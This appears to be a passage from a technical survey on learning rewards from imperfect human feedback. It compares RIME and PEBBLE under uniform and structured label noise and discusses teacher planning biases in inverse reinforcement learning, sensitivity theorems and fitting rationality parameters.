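4. It reverses those whose surprise is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. These are labels to which the reward model gave less than one chance in a thousand.
5. It leaves out the labels in between and trains the reward model on the rest. Every label is tested again at the next update, so one that RIME has left out can return.

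The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose no correct label has a loss above ρ. The reward model then gives every correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so it gives every wrong choice at most 1 − e^(−ρ). A wrong label must therefore have a surprise of at least

−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.2, correct labels have a surprise of at most 0.2 and wrong ones at least 1.7, so any threshold in between separates them. RIME estimates ρ from the largest loss among the labels it kept last time. Because new behaviour can make correct labels more surprising, it also adds a margin proportional to how much the surprises vary. This margin starts large and shrinks during training.

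The argument requires the two ranges to separate, which happens only if ρ is below ln 2 (about 0.69). The reward model must therefore already favour the right answer on every correctly labelled pair. RIME cannot verify this, and it is false at the start of training.

On Walker with 1,000 labels and a 30% mistake rate, PEBBLE's average return was 431. Training the reward model early raised it to 483 alone, the two thresholds raised it to 457 alone, and both changes together raised it to 741.

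### RIME's results at each error rate

The table gives average returns for the walking tasks and success rates (%) for the arm tasks, over five runs. Within each row, the number of labels is the same at every error rate.

| Task and labels | RIME, 10% | RIME, 20% | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 10% | PEBBLE, 20% | PEBBLE, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
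| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 93.1 | 21.6 | 17.8 |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 | 36.6 | 20.0 | 15.7 |

RIME's advantage is largest at a 20% error rate, where PEBBLE fails on Button Press and RIME succeeds nine times in ten. At 30% with these budgets, RIME is no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and looks worse on Hammer. Cheng and colleagues' main comparisons show RIME more favorably because they allow every algorithm at least twice as many labels once the error rate reaches 20%. With the larger budgets and a 30% error rate, RIME scored 741 on Walker, 301 on Quadruped, 80% on Button Press and 58.5% on Hammer.

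Extra labels stop helping much when around 40% of them are mistakes. On Walker, 1,000 labels with 40% mistakes gave a return of 498, and 10,000 gave 555. By the rule in the previous section, offsetting 40% mistakes takes about 25 times as many labels, so a tenfold increase would not be enough even for an ideal learner. At 45%, 1,000 labels gave a return of 164, close to the 145 that RIME got from 5,000 labels assigned at random.

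Algorithms designed to need fewer labels were often more sensitive to wrong ones. SURF, which labels extra pairs with its own reward model, averaged 211 on Walker across five error rates, while PEBBLE averaged 692 and RIME 838. If SURF's reward model has learned from wrong labels, it produces more wrong labels.

A much simpler filter, which discards up to 30% of the labels, choosing the most surprising ones, came close to RIME on some tasks. When 30% of the labels were wrong, it scored 295 on Quadruped and 74% on Button Press, against RIME's 301 and 80%, but it was well behind on Walker and Hammer. The simple filter had an advantage because its 30% limit happened to match the true error rate, which nobody would know in practice.

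### What later methods changed

RIME identifies wrong labels using only its reward model, which it trained on the other labels. Several later methods add other sources of information. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that share the labels they consider clean, and adds a few expert demonstrations. Li and colleagues say it withstands error rates of up to 40%, but they did not test it because its code was unavailable. *Residual Reward Models* starts with a predefined reward function and uses preferences only to correct it. The method remained effective with the Stoc teacher and with a 10% error rate. At 15%, it performed worse but still better than the baselines.

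*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns how far to trust each of several experts giving feedback, instead of judging labels one at a time. For language models, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features of the text to estimate the probability of error for each pair of answers, and trains the language model at the same time. On data with such errors, the method predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary direct preference optimisation.

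Tests have changed more slowly than methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still describes swapping a fixed proportion of labels at random as a standard protocol. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a more varied teacher. Each label it corrupts gets one of five B-Pref error types, chosen at random, so the same simulated user can be short-sighted about one clip and make a plain mistake about the next.

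Random flips cannot account for some human data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the ground-truth reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons. A teacher who answered by tossing a coin would contradict it about 50% of the time. Unless the samples were small, these people must have been judging the content of the clips by a rule that differed from the reward, whether or not that rule was mistaken.

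### Errors that depend on the pair

Li and colleagues tested several alternatives to uniform noise. Feature-dependent noise gives each pair its own error probability, the N defined in the previous section. The oracle in these experiments always picks the segment with the higher return, so the teacher is wrong about a pair with probability N.

Similarity noise makes errors more likely when two clips are alike. One version, Distance, compares the recorded states and actions directly. Another, VAE, uses a neural network called a variational autoencoder to compress each clip into a short numerical description, then compares the descriptions.

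Magnitude noise depends on a physical feature that might confuse a spectator. On the walking and running tasks the feature is torque, the turning force at the joints, and on the arm tasks it is the movement of the gripper. If Δ is the difference in average magnitude between the clips, the formula is

N = σ( log(1 + |Δ|) × sign(Δ) ),

where σ is the logistic function. As printed, this formula cannot produce the error rates in the experiments. Swapping the two clips turns N into 1 − N, so half the labels would be wrong on average if the clips came in random order. It also contradicts the paper's assumption that order does not matter. The experiments presumably included a further step that selected pairs with large differences, as the description of the results implies.

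Margin noise ranks pairs by how close the learner's current reward model puts their totals, then reverses the labels of the closest ones. To produce 20% noise, it reverses the closest fifth. Hybrid noise combines this ranking with one of the others:

score = α × (feature score) + (1 − α) × (margin score).

The teacher errs on the pairs with the highest scores. These errors are pure margin noise when α = 0 and depend only on the feature when α = 1.

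The last variant has no formula. Li and colleagues used vision-language models (which accept both images and text) as teachers and measured how often the models' answers contradicted the ground truth.

### Which errors did more harm

Li and colleagues tested the variants with formulas on Walker, Quadruped, the running task HalfCheetah and three arm tasks. They corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels and averaged five runs of each combination. RIME had 1,000 labels on Walker and HalfCheetah, 4,000 on Quadruped, and 20,000 or 80,000 on the arm tasks.

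The table shows how often RIME's final return was lower with each variant than with the same percentage of uniform flips. Each group has twelve comparisons, from three tasks at four error rates.

| Noise | Lower return than uniform: walking and running | Lower return than uniform: arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Margin | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Similarity (Distance) | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
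| Similarity (VAE) | 8 of 12 | not reported |
| Distance and margin | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| VAE and margin | 9 of 12 | not reported |
| Magnitude and margin | 12 of 12 | not reported |

If a variant were exactly as harmful as uniform flips, it would be harder in about six of twelve comparisons and easier in the rest. By that standard, magnitude noise was no harder than uniform noise and may have been easier. With 40% errors on the button task, RIME earned 2,907 under magnitude noise and 1,238 under uniform noise. Margin noise and the hybrids were usually harder than uniform noise, especially on the arm tasks. The most extreme case was HalfCheetah with 40% errors, where RIME earned 309 with uniform flips, 2 with margin noise and almost zero with distance and margin noise combined.

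The task mattered as much as the type of error. Structured noise gave a lower return than uniform noise in 26 of 28 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 21 of 28 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 28 on Walker.

Some of these counts are less reliable than they look. For each task and error rate, all the variants are compared with the same five uniform-noise runs. On Quadruped at 10%, those runs averaged 575 with a standard deviation of 270, and every variant scored lower. A few lucky uniform-noise runs could have made all the variants look harmful. The magnitude-and-margin hybrid's perfect record should also be treated with caution, because Li and colleagues tried several values of α and reported an "optimum" one for each task and error rate. If they chose the values that hurt RIME most, the hybrid had an advantage the other variants lacked.

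The vision-language models gave mixed results. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the smallest model was wrong on 46% of pairs. An agent trained on its labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform flips at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so they did little harm. A larger model was wrong on 7% of pairs, yet the agent's return was −158, compared with −22 under 7% uniform flips. The larger model had only one run, so this difference may be due to chance. In a robot soccer task, neither the models' labels nor uniform flips at matching rates produced a policy that solved the task.

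### Did algorithms without a filter beat RIME?

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree. None of these three has a way to remove wrong labels. The paper's main finding is that RIME, despite its filter, was often not the best of the four. According to the text, this happened in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in the paper's tables give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28% (26, 16 and 9 of 32 cases).

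Even these lower figures make RIME look worse than it was. If four algorithms were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. RIME did worse than that only on HalfCheetah.

Comparing RIME only with PEBBLE is more informative, because RIME is PEBBLE with a filter and an early start for the reward model. With structured noise, RIME had the higher return in 10 of 28 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 20 of 28 on Walker and 24 of 28 on Quadruped. On the arm tasks, it did better in 39 of 48. RIME's additions usually helped even with errors they weren't designed for, but on HalfCheetah they hurt more often than they helped.

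On the walking and running tasks, RIME also beat PEBBLE in about two-thirds of comparisons with both kinds of noise: 54 of 84 with structured noise and 8 of 12 with uniform noise. Because RIME sometimes lost with uniform noise too, the structure of the noise cannot explain all of its losses.

Both teams tested RIME and PEBBLE on Walker with 30% uniform flips and 1,000 labels. RIME scored 741 and PEBBLE 431 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but RIME scored 363 and PEBBLE 535 in Li and colleagues' experiments. The difference between RIME's two scores is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is larger than most of the differences between types of noise. Something in the implementation or settings must have differed. Until someone identifies it, the Walker results are weak evidence about how well RIME handles any kind of error.

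The clearest evidence that structured errors can defeat RIME's filter comes from HalfCheetah with the distance-and-margin hybrid. Averaged over the four error rates, RIME's return fell from 497 with uniform flips to 341 with the hybrid, while the return of PEBBLE, which has no filter, rose from 480 to 525.

### Why a filter can miss structured errors

RIME detects wrong labels by their conflict with the reward model's predictions, so it can catch only surprising errors. Uniform flips are often surprising because they fall on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, and most pairs similar to a flipped one are labelled correctly, so the reward model can learn the right answer from them. If the model gives the right answer a 95% chance, a flipped label has a surprise of 3.0. In Cheng and colleagues' runs with 30% mistakes, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press,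 so RIME would discard that label on either task.

Margin noise affects pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 55%, the correct label has a surprise of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.80. With Walker's threshold, RIME can't tell them apart and keeps both. The wrong label then pushes the reward model in the wrong direction on the pairs where a correct label would help most. Uncertainty sampling makes this worse because it selects such pairs for labeling.

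Errors that share a feature are a different problem for RIME, which relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Random flips are exceptions, but a teacher who is wrong about a whole class of similar clips creates a pattern. If the reward model learns that pattern, correct labels look like errors, and RIME may discard or even reverse them. On Button Press, the threshold ended up at 0.71, which corresponds to a probability of 49%, so the filter kept little except labels that agreed with the reward model's predictions. This works well if the reward model is mostly right, but it also prevents the model's mistakes from being corrected.

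Structured errors can also be easier to handle because some wrong labels do less damage than others. Two clips that are nearly identical in every state and action usually earn nearly the same reward, so reversing their order misleads the reward model only slightly. Li and colleagues give this reason for RIME's tolerance of Distance noise on some tasks, and it also fits the CartPole result. RIME may cope with magnitude noise because clips with very different torques also tend to differ clearly in reward, which makes the flipped labels easy to spot. Li and colleagues suggest instead that RIME recognises high-torque samples as unreliable, but this is less likely because its filter measures only surprise and does not look for features that wrong labels share.

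An algorithm could do better if it were given information about which pairs the teacher finds difficult. Li and colleagues tested this on Walker with similarity noise by giving less weight to labels on similar clips, or ignoring them. This consistently outperformed standard RIME when the algorithm was also given the error rate. Without the error rate, using only the half of the labels least likely to be wrong still helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong. A developer working with real people would first have to discover what kind of errors they make. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes a step toward this with a method for robots that learn from demonstrations. The method looks for features that the demonstrations left unclear and asks for preferences about them.

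### Does margin noise describe a person?

Margin noise is meant to represent a teacher who struggles with close calls, but it uses the learner's reward model to select which labels to reverse, and a person labelling clips cannot see that model. A pair that the reward model scores as close may be easy for a person. Early in training, for example, the reward model might predict equal total rewards for a robot that is walking and one that has fallen over. The margin teacher always mislabels such a pair, which almost anyone would label correctly.

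The teacher resembles a person more closely as the reward model becomes more accurate, because pairs with close predicted totals then usually have close true totals too. Even so, the teacher gets every one of these pairs wrong instead of guessing.

Margin noise also complicates comparisons between algorithms. Two algorithms have different reward models, so they receive wrong labels on different pairs, even when the clips are identical. A person's mistakes in labelling those clips would not depend on which algorithm used the labels. When PEBBLE does better than RIME under margin noise, it may handle errors better, or its reward model may have led to less harmful errors.

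B-Pref's Stoc teacher models human errors on close calls more realistically than margin noise does, because its errors depend on the true difference in reward. Margin noise makes more sense as a stress test. It resembles a test that Li and colleagues call adversarial, in which the teacher uses the ground truth to place wrong labels where RIME's filter is least likely to detect them. That attack produced lower returns than uniform flips in all twelve comparisons on the arm tasks, but higher returns at every error rate on Walker. This is another reason to treat the Walker results with care, since an attack designed around RIME's detection rule would be expected to do more damage than random errors.

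## Teachers with systematic planning biases

SimTeacher's errors arise when a teacher reviews finished clips. A teacher can also demonstrate a task, such as driving a simulated car, and an algorithm can infer the reward from the demonstration. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, depends on how well the teacher plans. Two drivers with the same goals may drive differently because one plans less far ahead, and an algorithm that ignores this will infer different goals for them.

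Most research on planning biases uses demonstrations, so its results need some care before they can be applied to a teacher who compares clips.

### The Bellman update

A standard way to plan is to calculate the value of every state, meaning the total reward that one can expect to collect from there on. The Bellman update does this by looking one step ahead. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the value of the state that follows and averages over the possible outcomes. It then keeps the result for the best action:

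V_new(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) · [r + γ · V_old(s′)],

where s is the current state, s′ is a state that might follow, P(s′) is its probability under the chosen action, and r is the reward for the step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. All values start at zero, and the planner repeats the update until they stop changing.

Suppose a person stands at a fork. A small prize worth 1 is one step to the left, and a large prize worth 4 is four steps to the right. Either prize ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The first update gives a value of 4 to the square beside the large prize. The second gives 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 to the square before that, and the third gives 3.61 to the next one. Going right from the fork gets its value of 3.43 only in the fourth update. Going left is worth 1, so a rational person goes right.

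### Eight ways to alter the update

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) create biased teachers by changing one part of the update at a time. A number controls the strength of each bias.

| Bias | What changes | Rational when |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice (Boltzmann) | An average weighted by exp(β × value) replaces the maximum, and the teacher picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value) | β is infinite |
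| Illusion of control | P(s′) becomes P(s′)ⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1 | n = 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | P(s′) becomes P(s′) · exp(ω[r + γV(s′)]), rescaled to sum to 1 | ω = 0 |
| Distorted reward (prospect) | A gain r becomes log(1 + r), and a loss becomes −c · log(1 + size of loss) | never exactly |
| Attention to extremes | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) replaces r + γV(s′) | never exactly |
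| Short-sighted discount | γ is lower than the task's own value | γ is correct |
| Short horizon | The planner stops after h updates | h is large |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) replaces r + γV(s′) | k = 0, without discounting |

Both kinds of short-sightedness can make a person at the fork take the wrong path. With a horizon of three updates, the person still can't see the large prize from the fork, so they go left. With a low discount factor, the person sees the large prize but values it at only 4γ³, which is less than 1 if γ is below 0.63. At γ = 0.6, they value it at 0.86, so they again go left.

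An optimistic teacher overestimates the probability of good outcomes. If an action has an even chance of yielding a reward of 4 or nothing, an optimist with ω = 0.5 gives the good outcome a weight of e² = 7.4 against 1 for the bad one, and so acts as if the chance of success were 88%. A pessimist with ω = −0.5 acts as if it were 12%. In the distorted-reward version, the teacher values a reward of 4 at 1.61 and a reward of 1 at 0.69, so the larger reward seems only 2.3 times as good as the smaller one. A teacher who attends to extremes judges a course of action by its highest single reward when α is 1, and by its immediate reward when α is 0.

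Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the teacher chooses noisily, which is a strange model of a person. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational teacher would need to know the exact value of every action, yet would still sometimes choose a worse one. This model does not describe a teacher who errs because they cannot work out those values.

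### What happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues tested these teachers on twenty randomly generated tasks with ten states and two actions. The reward depended on three unknown numbers, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate rewards. A simulated teacher demonstrated 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the algorithm used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate. The score was the log loss, −ln of the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all 64 candidates gives a score of 4.16.

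When the algorithm treated every teacher as noisily rational with β = 10, inference was much worse than with the correct model, and could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial guess. The choice of model mattered far more than how biased the teacher was. Chan and colleagues found the same kind of harm in a simulated driving task.

The fork shows how watching a teacher can be worse than guessing. Suppose an algorithm knows that the large prize is worth 4, but thinks the small one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5. The true value is 1. A short-sighted teacher with γ = 0.6 would go left in either case, so an algorithm with the correct model learns nothing when the teacher does so. An algorithm that assumes a rational but noisy teacher takes the move to the left as evidence that the small prize is worth 5:

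| Model of the teacher | Probability given to the true reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.6 (correct) | 50% | 0.69 |
| Noisily rational, β = 1 | 9% | 2.4 |
| Noisily rational, β = 10 | about 3 in 100 billion | 24.3 |

The algorithm is less able to attribute the move to random error when it assumes a higher β. As with biased labels, more demonstrations would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

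An approximate model of the teacher's bias may be enough to avoid most of this damage. In many cases, an algorithm that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing a short horizon with a low discount factor also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

### Why a biased teacher can reveal more

More surprisingly, Chan and colleagues found that an algorithm that knows exactly how a teacher is biased can learn more from that teacher than from a rational one. In the random tasks, this happened for at least one setting of every bias except the distorted reward, given enough data. With 30 steps, the most informative teacher was an optimist with ω = 3.16, followed by one with n = 0.1 in the illusion-of-control formula. The second teacher underestimates its control, treating a 90% chance of one outcome over another as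 about 55%.

Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each bias and compared it with the rational teacher on the same data. This shows that some biases are informative, but not that people's actual biases are among them.

A teacher's behaviour is informative only if a different reward would have changed it, so which teacher reveals more depends on which rewards the algorithm has to distinguish. Suppose the small prize at the fork is worth either 0 or 1. A rational teacher goes right in both cases, which reveals nothing about the prize's value. The short-sighted teacher with γ = 0.6 goes right if the prize is worth 0 and left if it is worth 1, so a single demonstration reveals the value. But if the prize might be worth 1 or 5, as in the earlier example, the rational teacher's choice reveals the value and the short-sighted teacher's does not.

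Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, which is how much seeing the teacher's policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. They prove that mutual information can be zero for a rational teacher and as large as possible for an irrational one. In their first proof, one action is always best, however large its reward, so a rational teacher always does the same thing. The irrational teacher in that proof is contrived to have a different policy for each reward, but they prove a similar result for ordinary Boltzmann noise.

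The driving experiment gives a more natural example. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up speed. Chan and colleagues tested drivers who planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead under four versions of the reward, which differed in how much speed mattered. The driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged in every version. The other two merged when speed mattered less, but left the road to overtake when it mattered most.

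| Planning horizon | Information gained (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of learned and true reward | Return from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a second learning method. The return is scaled so that the best possible driving scores 1 and going straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. With the 7-step driver, the first method learned almost nothing about the reward. The second recovered a reward quite unlike the true one but produced fairly good driving. A short-sighted teacher therefore helps much more with identifying the reward than with performing this task. Chan and colleagues started the second method's search from the true reward, which would be impossible in practice.

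If the aim is only to repeat a task under the same conditions, an algorithm can imitate a rational teacher without knowing the reward. Identifying the reward matters more when the algorithm has to act under new conditions. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly, though they did not test this with people.

### How accurate does the model of the teacher have to be?

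No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one theorem showing that small model errors can cause large reward errors, and another giving conditions under which they cause only small ones. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters, and model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much more surprising the teacher's actions are, on average, under the assumed model than under the teacher's true probabilities.

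The pessimistic theorem covers any task with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any finite set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the teacher, there is a teacher who differs from the model by as little as one likes and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The squared error between this teacher's true reward and the learned reward exceeds half the largest possible value.

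To construct such a teacher, Hong and colleagues start with the assumed model and choose a reward far from the one the algorithm will infer. Under that reward, they raise the probability of the recorded actions, but only within a tiny window around each one. All the data fall inside these windows, but the windows are so narrow that the teacher's overall behaviour hardly changes. A real person is unlikely to have a bias like this, because it would have to make them more likely to press the pedal to exactly 41.37%, say, but no more likely to press it to 41.36% or 41.38%.

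The optimistic theorem requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter moves away from its best-fitting value, the observed actions become steadily less likely, at a rate of at least c. Under this condition,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × model error.

A simplified argument that assumes unlimited data shows why. The algorithm chooses the reward that makes the teacher's actions least surprising under its model. The true reward may make them more surprising, but by no more than the model error, because no model can predict the actions better on average than the teacher's own probabilities. Log-concavity means that moving a distance d from the best-fitting reward adds at least (c/2)d² to the surprise. If the true reward is at distance d, then (c/2)d² is at most the model error, which gives the bound.

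With c = 0.5 and a model error of 0.01, the squared reward error is at most 0.04, so the typical distance is at most 0.2. Halving that bound requires a model error four times smaller.

Ordinary behaviour can violate the log-concavity condition, which rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter increases and then becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

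They also bound the model error for particular biases. For short-sightedness, the bound is proportional to the difference between the teacher's discount factor and the assumed one, but the multiplier can be very large. In a grid task like theirs, with five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the bound for a teacher with γ = 0.9 is 1,200. The squared reward error in their experiment could not exceed 4, since the true parameter was 3 and the candidates ran from 1 to 4. The formula therefore indicates how the error grows but does not usefully limit its size.

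The experimental results were more encouraging than these numbers. Hong and colleagues used three grid layouts and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated teachers misjudged the physics, were short-sighted or had not finished learning the game. In every case, when the error in the model of the teacher was small, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

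Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them as a group. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the imitation. This is reassuring, but the assumed models were all blends of optimal play and the correct model. The experiment did not test other kinds of error that a researcher's model of a person might contain.

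Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a similar reward, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for many models of behaviour, this is not guaranteed.

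This happens because some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step leaves the best policy unchanged, because the additions cancel over time. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.94 cannot determine from behaviour whether the reward contains such a term, so the reward it infers may include one. If the true γ is 0.95, the term does not fully cancel, leaving an error of 0.01 × Φ(s′). Φ can be any size, so the error can be too. At a state where Φ is 1,000, the error is 10 points, more than the two prizes at the fork combined.

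Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the data identify a single reward, and the rewards in their experiments each had only one unknown number. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A small modelling error is less dangerous when the designer restricts the reward to a few meaningful quantities than when a neural network can represent almost any function of the state.

### Fitting β to each type of feedback

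A developer who cannot identify a teacher's bias could at least measure how reliable the teacher is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues do this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway along its route. They first tell the teacher which reward to pursue and record the teacher's choices. They then find the β that gives those choices the highest probability, which is called the maximum-likelihood estimate. For comparisons, this means maximising

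Σ −log(1 + exp(−β · dᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the known reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. If every pair differs by 2 units and the teacher picks the better option 73% of the time, the estimate is ln(0.73/0.27) / 2, or about 0.5. A teacher who never errs gets an infinite estimate.

The same calculation works for a biased teacher, although no value of β describes one exactly. Suppose the short-sighted teacher at the fork makes three calibration choices, with the small prize known to be worth 0, 1 and 5 in turn. The teacher goes right, left and left, and only the second choice is wrong. The best-fitting β is about 0.27. In the earlier example, an algorithm using this value gives the true reward a probability of 36%, which is better than the 9% with β = 1 but worse than the 50% with the correct model.

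Ghosal and colleagues found much the same pattern in simulation. Their teachers moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the algorithm had to infer the reward for each of four colours. It fitted β to five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward. They compared this method with one that fixed β at 1 and one that was given the teacher's exact bias.

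When teachers gave demonstrations, fitting β generally helped if they were short-sighted or focused on extremes, though often much less than knowing the bias did. For a teacher with both biases, regret (the share of achievable reward that the learned policy missed, relative to random behaviour) was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model.

Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best value varied so much between rewards that calibrating on known rewards gave little indication of the right value for an unknown one. When the teacher was extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no combination of reward and β reproduced the behaviour well. With a very short-sighted teacher, the model fitted the behaviour closely under every candidate reward, so the algorithm couldn't distinguish between the rewards.

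Some of the benefit may come simply from using a lower β. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for short-sighted demonstrations, the algorithm performed closer to the fitted version, and when they raised it to 5, the algorithm performed worse. They advise choosing a low value when no good estimate is available. Overestimating β makes the algorithm treat a teacher's mistakes as deliberate, while underestimating it mostly makes the algorithm more cautious.

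They also tested seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. For each reward, the algorithm fitted β to that person's feedback on the other four. Fitting β worked better than fixing it at 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34).

The interface probably explains much of this difference. Demonstrators had to steer at six steps a second, and their marker kept sliding if they hesitated. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour, and they made few mistakes. The study therefore shows that fitting β helps with clumsy demonstrations, but provides little evidence about planning biases. The p-values also come from 35 trials by seven people, so the trials were not independent.

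Using a separate β for each type of feedback helped most clearly when the algorithm could choose which type to request (p = 0.0001). If the algorithm treats a person's demonstrations and comparisons as equally reliable, it may keep requesting demonstrations that are full of errors. With separate values of β, it can request comparisons instead.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Most of these findings come from teachers who acted, not from teachers who judged:

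| Study | Biases in demonstrations | Biases in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | all eight | none |
| Hong and colleagues | false beliefs about physics or chance, short-sightedness, incomplete learning | none |
| Ghosal and colleagues | short-sightedness, attention to extremes, optimism | short-sightedness |

A distorted sense of reward is easy to apply to comparisons between clips if one assumes that people watching a clip feel each gain and loss as they would when acting. In the SimTeacher example, segment A has rewards of 3, 1 and 0, for a total of 4, and segment B has rewards of 0, 1 and 2, for a total of 3. The logarithmic distortion reduces these totals to 2.08 and 1.79, so a teacher with β = 1 would choose A 57% of the time instead of 73%.

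Optimism that biases a teacher's demonstrations may not affect their comparisons at all. A demonstrator has to predict what their actions will lead to, while someone comparing two finished clips can see the results. Ghosal and colleagues note that false beliefs about how the world responds to actions don't affect how a teacher adds up the rewards in each clip. These beliefs matter only if the teacher also considers what might have happened or what is likely to happen next.

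There is some evidence that people judge a clip partly by what they expect the agent to do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about how capable the agent was changed their preferences. For example, a clip of a car driving safely along a cliff edge looks good to someone who trusts the driver, but alarming to someone who expects the driver to mishandle the next bend. If teachers judge clips this way, optimism could also bias their comparisons.

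A short-sighted planner gives too little weight to late rewards, whereas SimTeacher's discount does this to early ones. With γ = 0.5, the planner's discount makes A worth 3.5 and B worth 1, so the planner prefers A, but SimTeacher prefers B with the same γ. Ghosal and colleagues describe their biased comparisons as using discounted cumulative reward, which normally means the planner's version. Their results should not be taken as evidence about B-Pref's Myopic teacher without checking which end of the clip their discount affects.

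In those comparisons, fitting β clearly helped over part of the range of γ. But even an algorithm with the correct model could recover the reward over a narrower range of γ from comparisons than from demonstrations. These results don't support the idea that a short-sighted teacher's comparisons would be unusually informative, as some short-sighted demonstrations are.

### Recent attempts to model the bias

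Several newer methods try to infer a bias along with the reward. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people pay attention to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the planning horizon vary by state, since a person may think further ahead at a difficult junction than on an open road. It also cites earlier work in which a ten-step horizon predicted people's route choices at least as well as an unlimited one. That supports including short horizons in simulations, though this evidence also comes from people who are acting rather than teaching.

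*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) tested errors of judgment rather than planning, such as anchoring on the first piece of information or continuing to invest in something because of money already spent. Simulated annotators compared pairs of texts, where one text gave a correct answer and the other gave an answer that reflected a known bias. They preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

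A fixed β only rescales the learned rewards, so it cannot correct such labels. Horter and colleagues therefore gave each comparison its own value:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, θ is the point at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. If three labels in four are wrong, the correct labels must have more than three times the average β of the wrong ones before the reward model favours the correct answer.

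On the larger of two datasets, the language model trained this way gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. The same model scored 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with any of the fixed values. When five out of six labels were wrong, the new method's score fell to 53.5%.

These results depend heavily on the language model that looks for biases. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points where the model recognised a type of bias more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point where it did little better than chance. The test is also unusually easy, because every pair has one biased answer and one correct answer, so recognising the bias is the same as knowing which answer is right. In ordinary feedback, both answers or neither may be biased.

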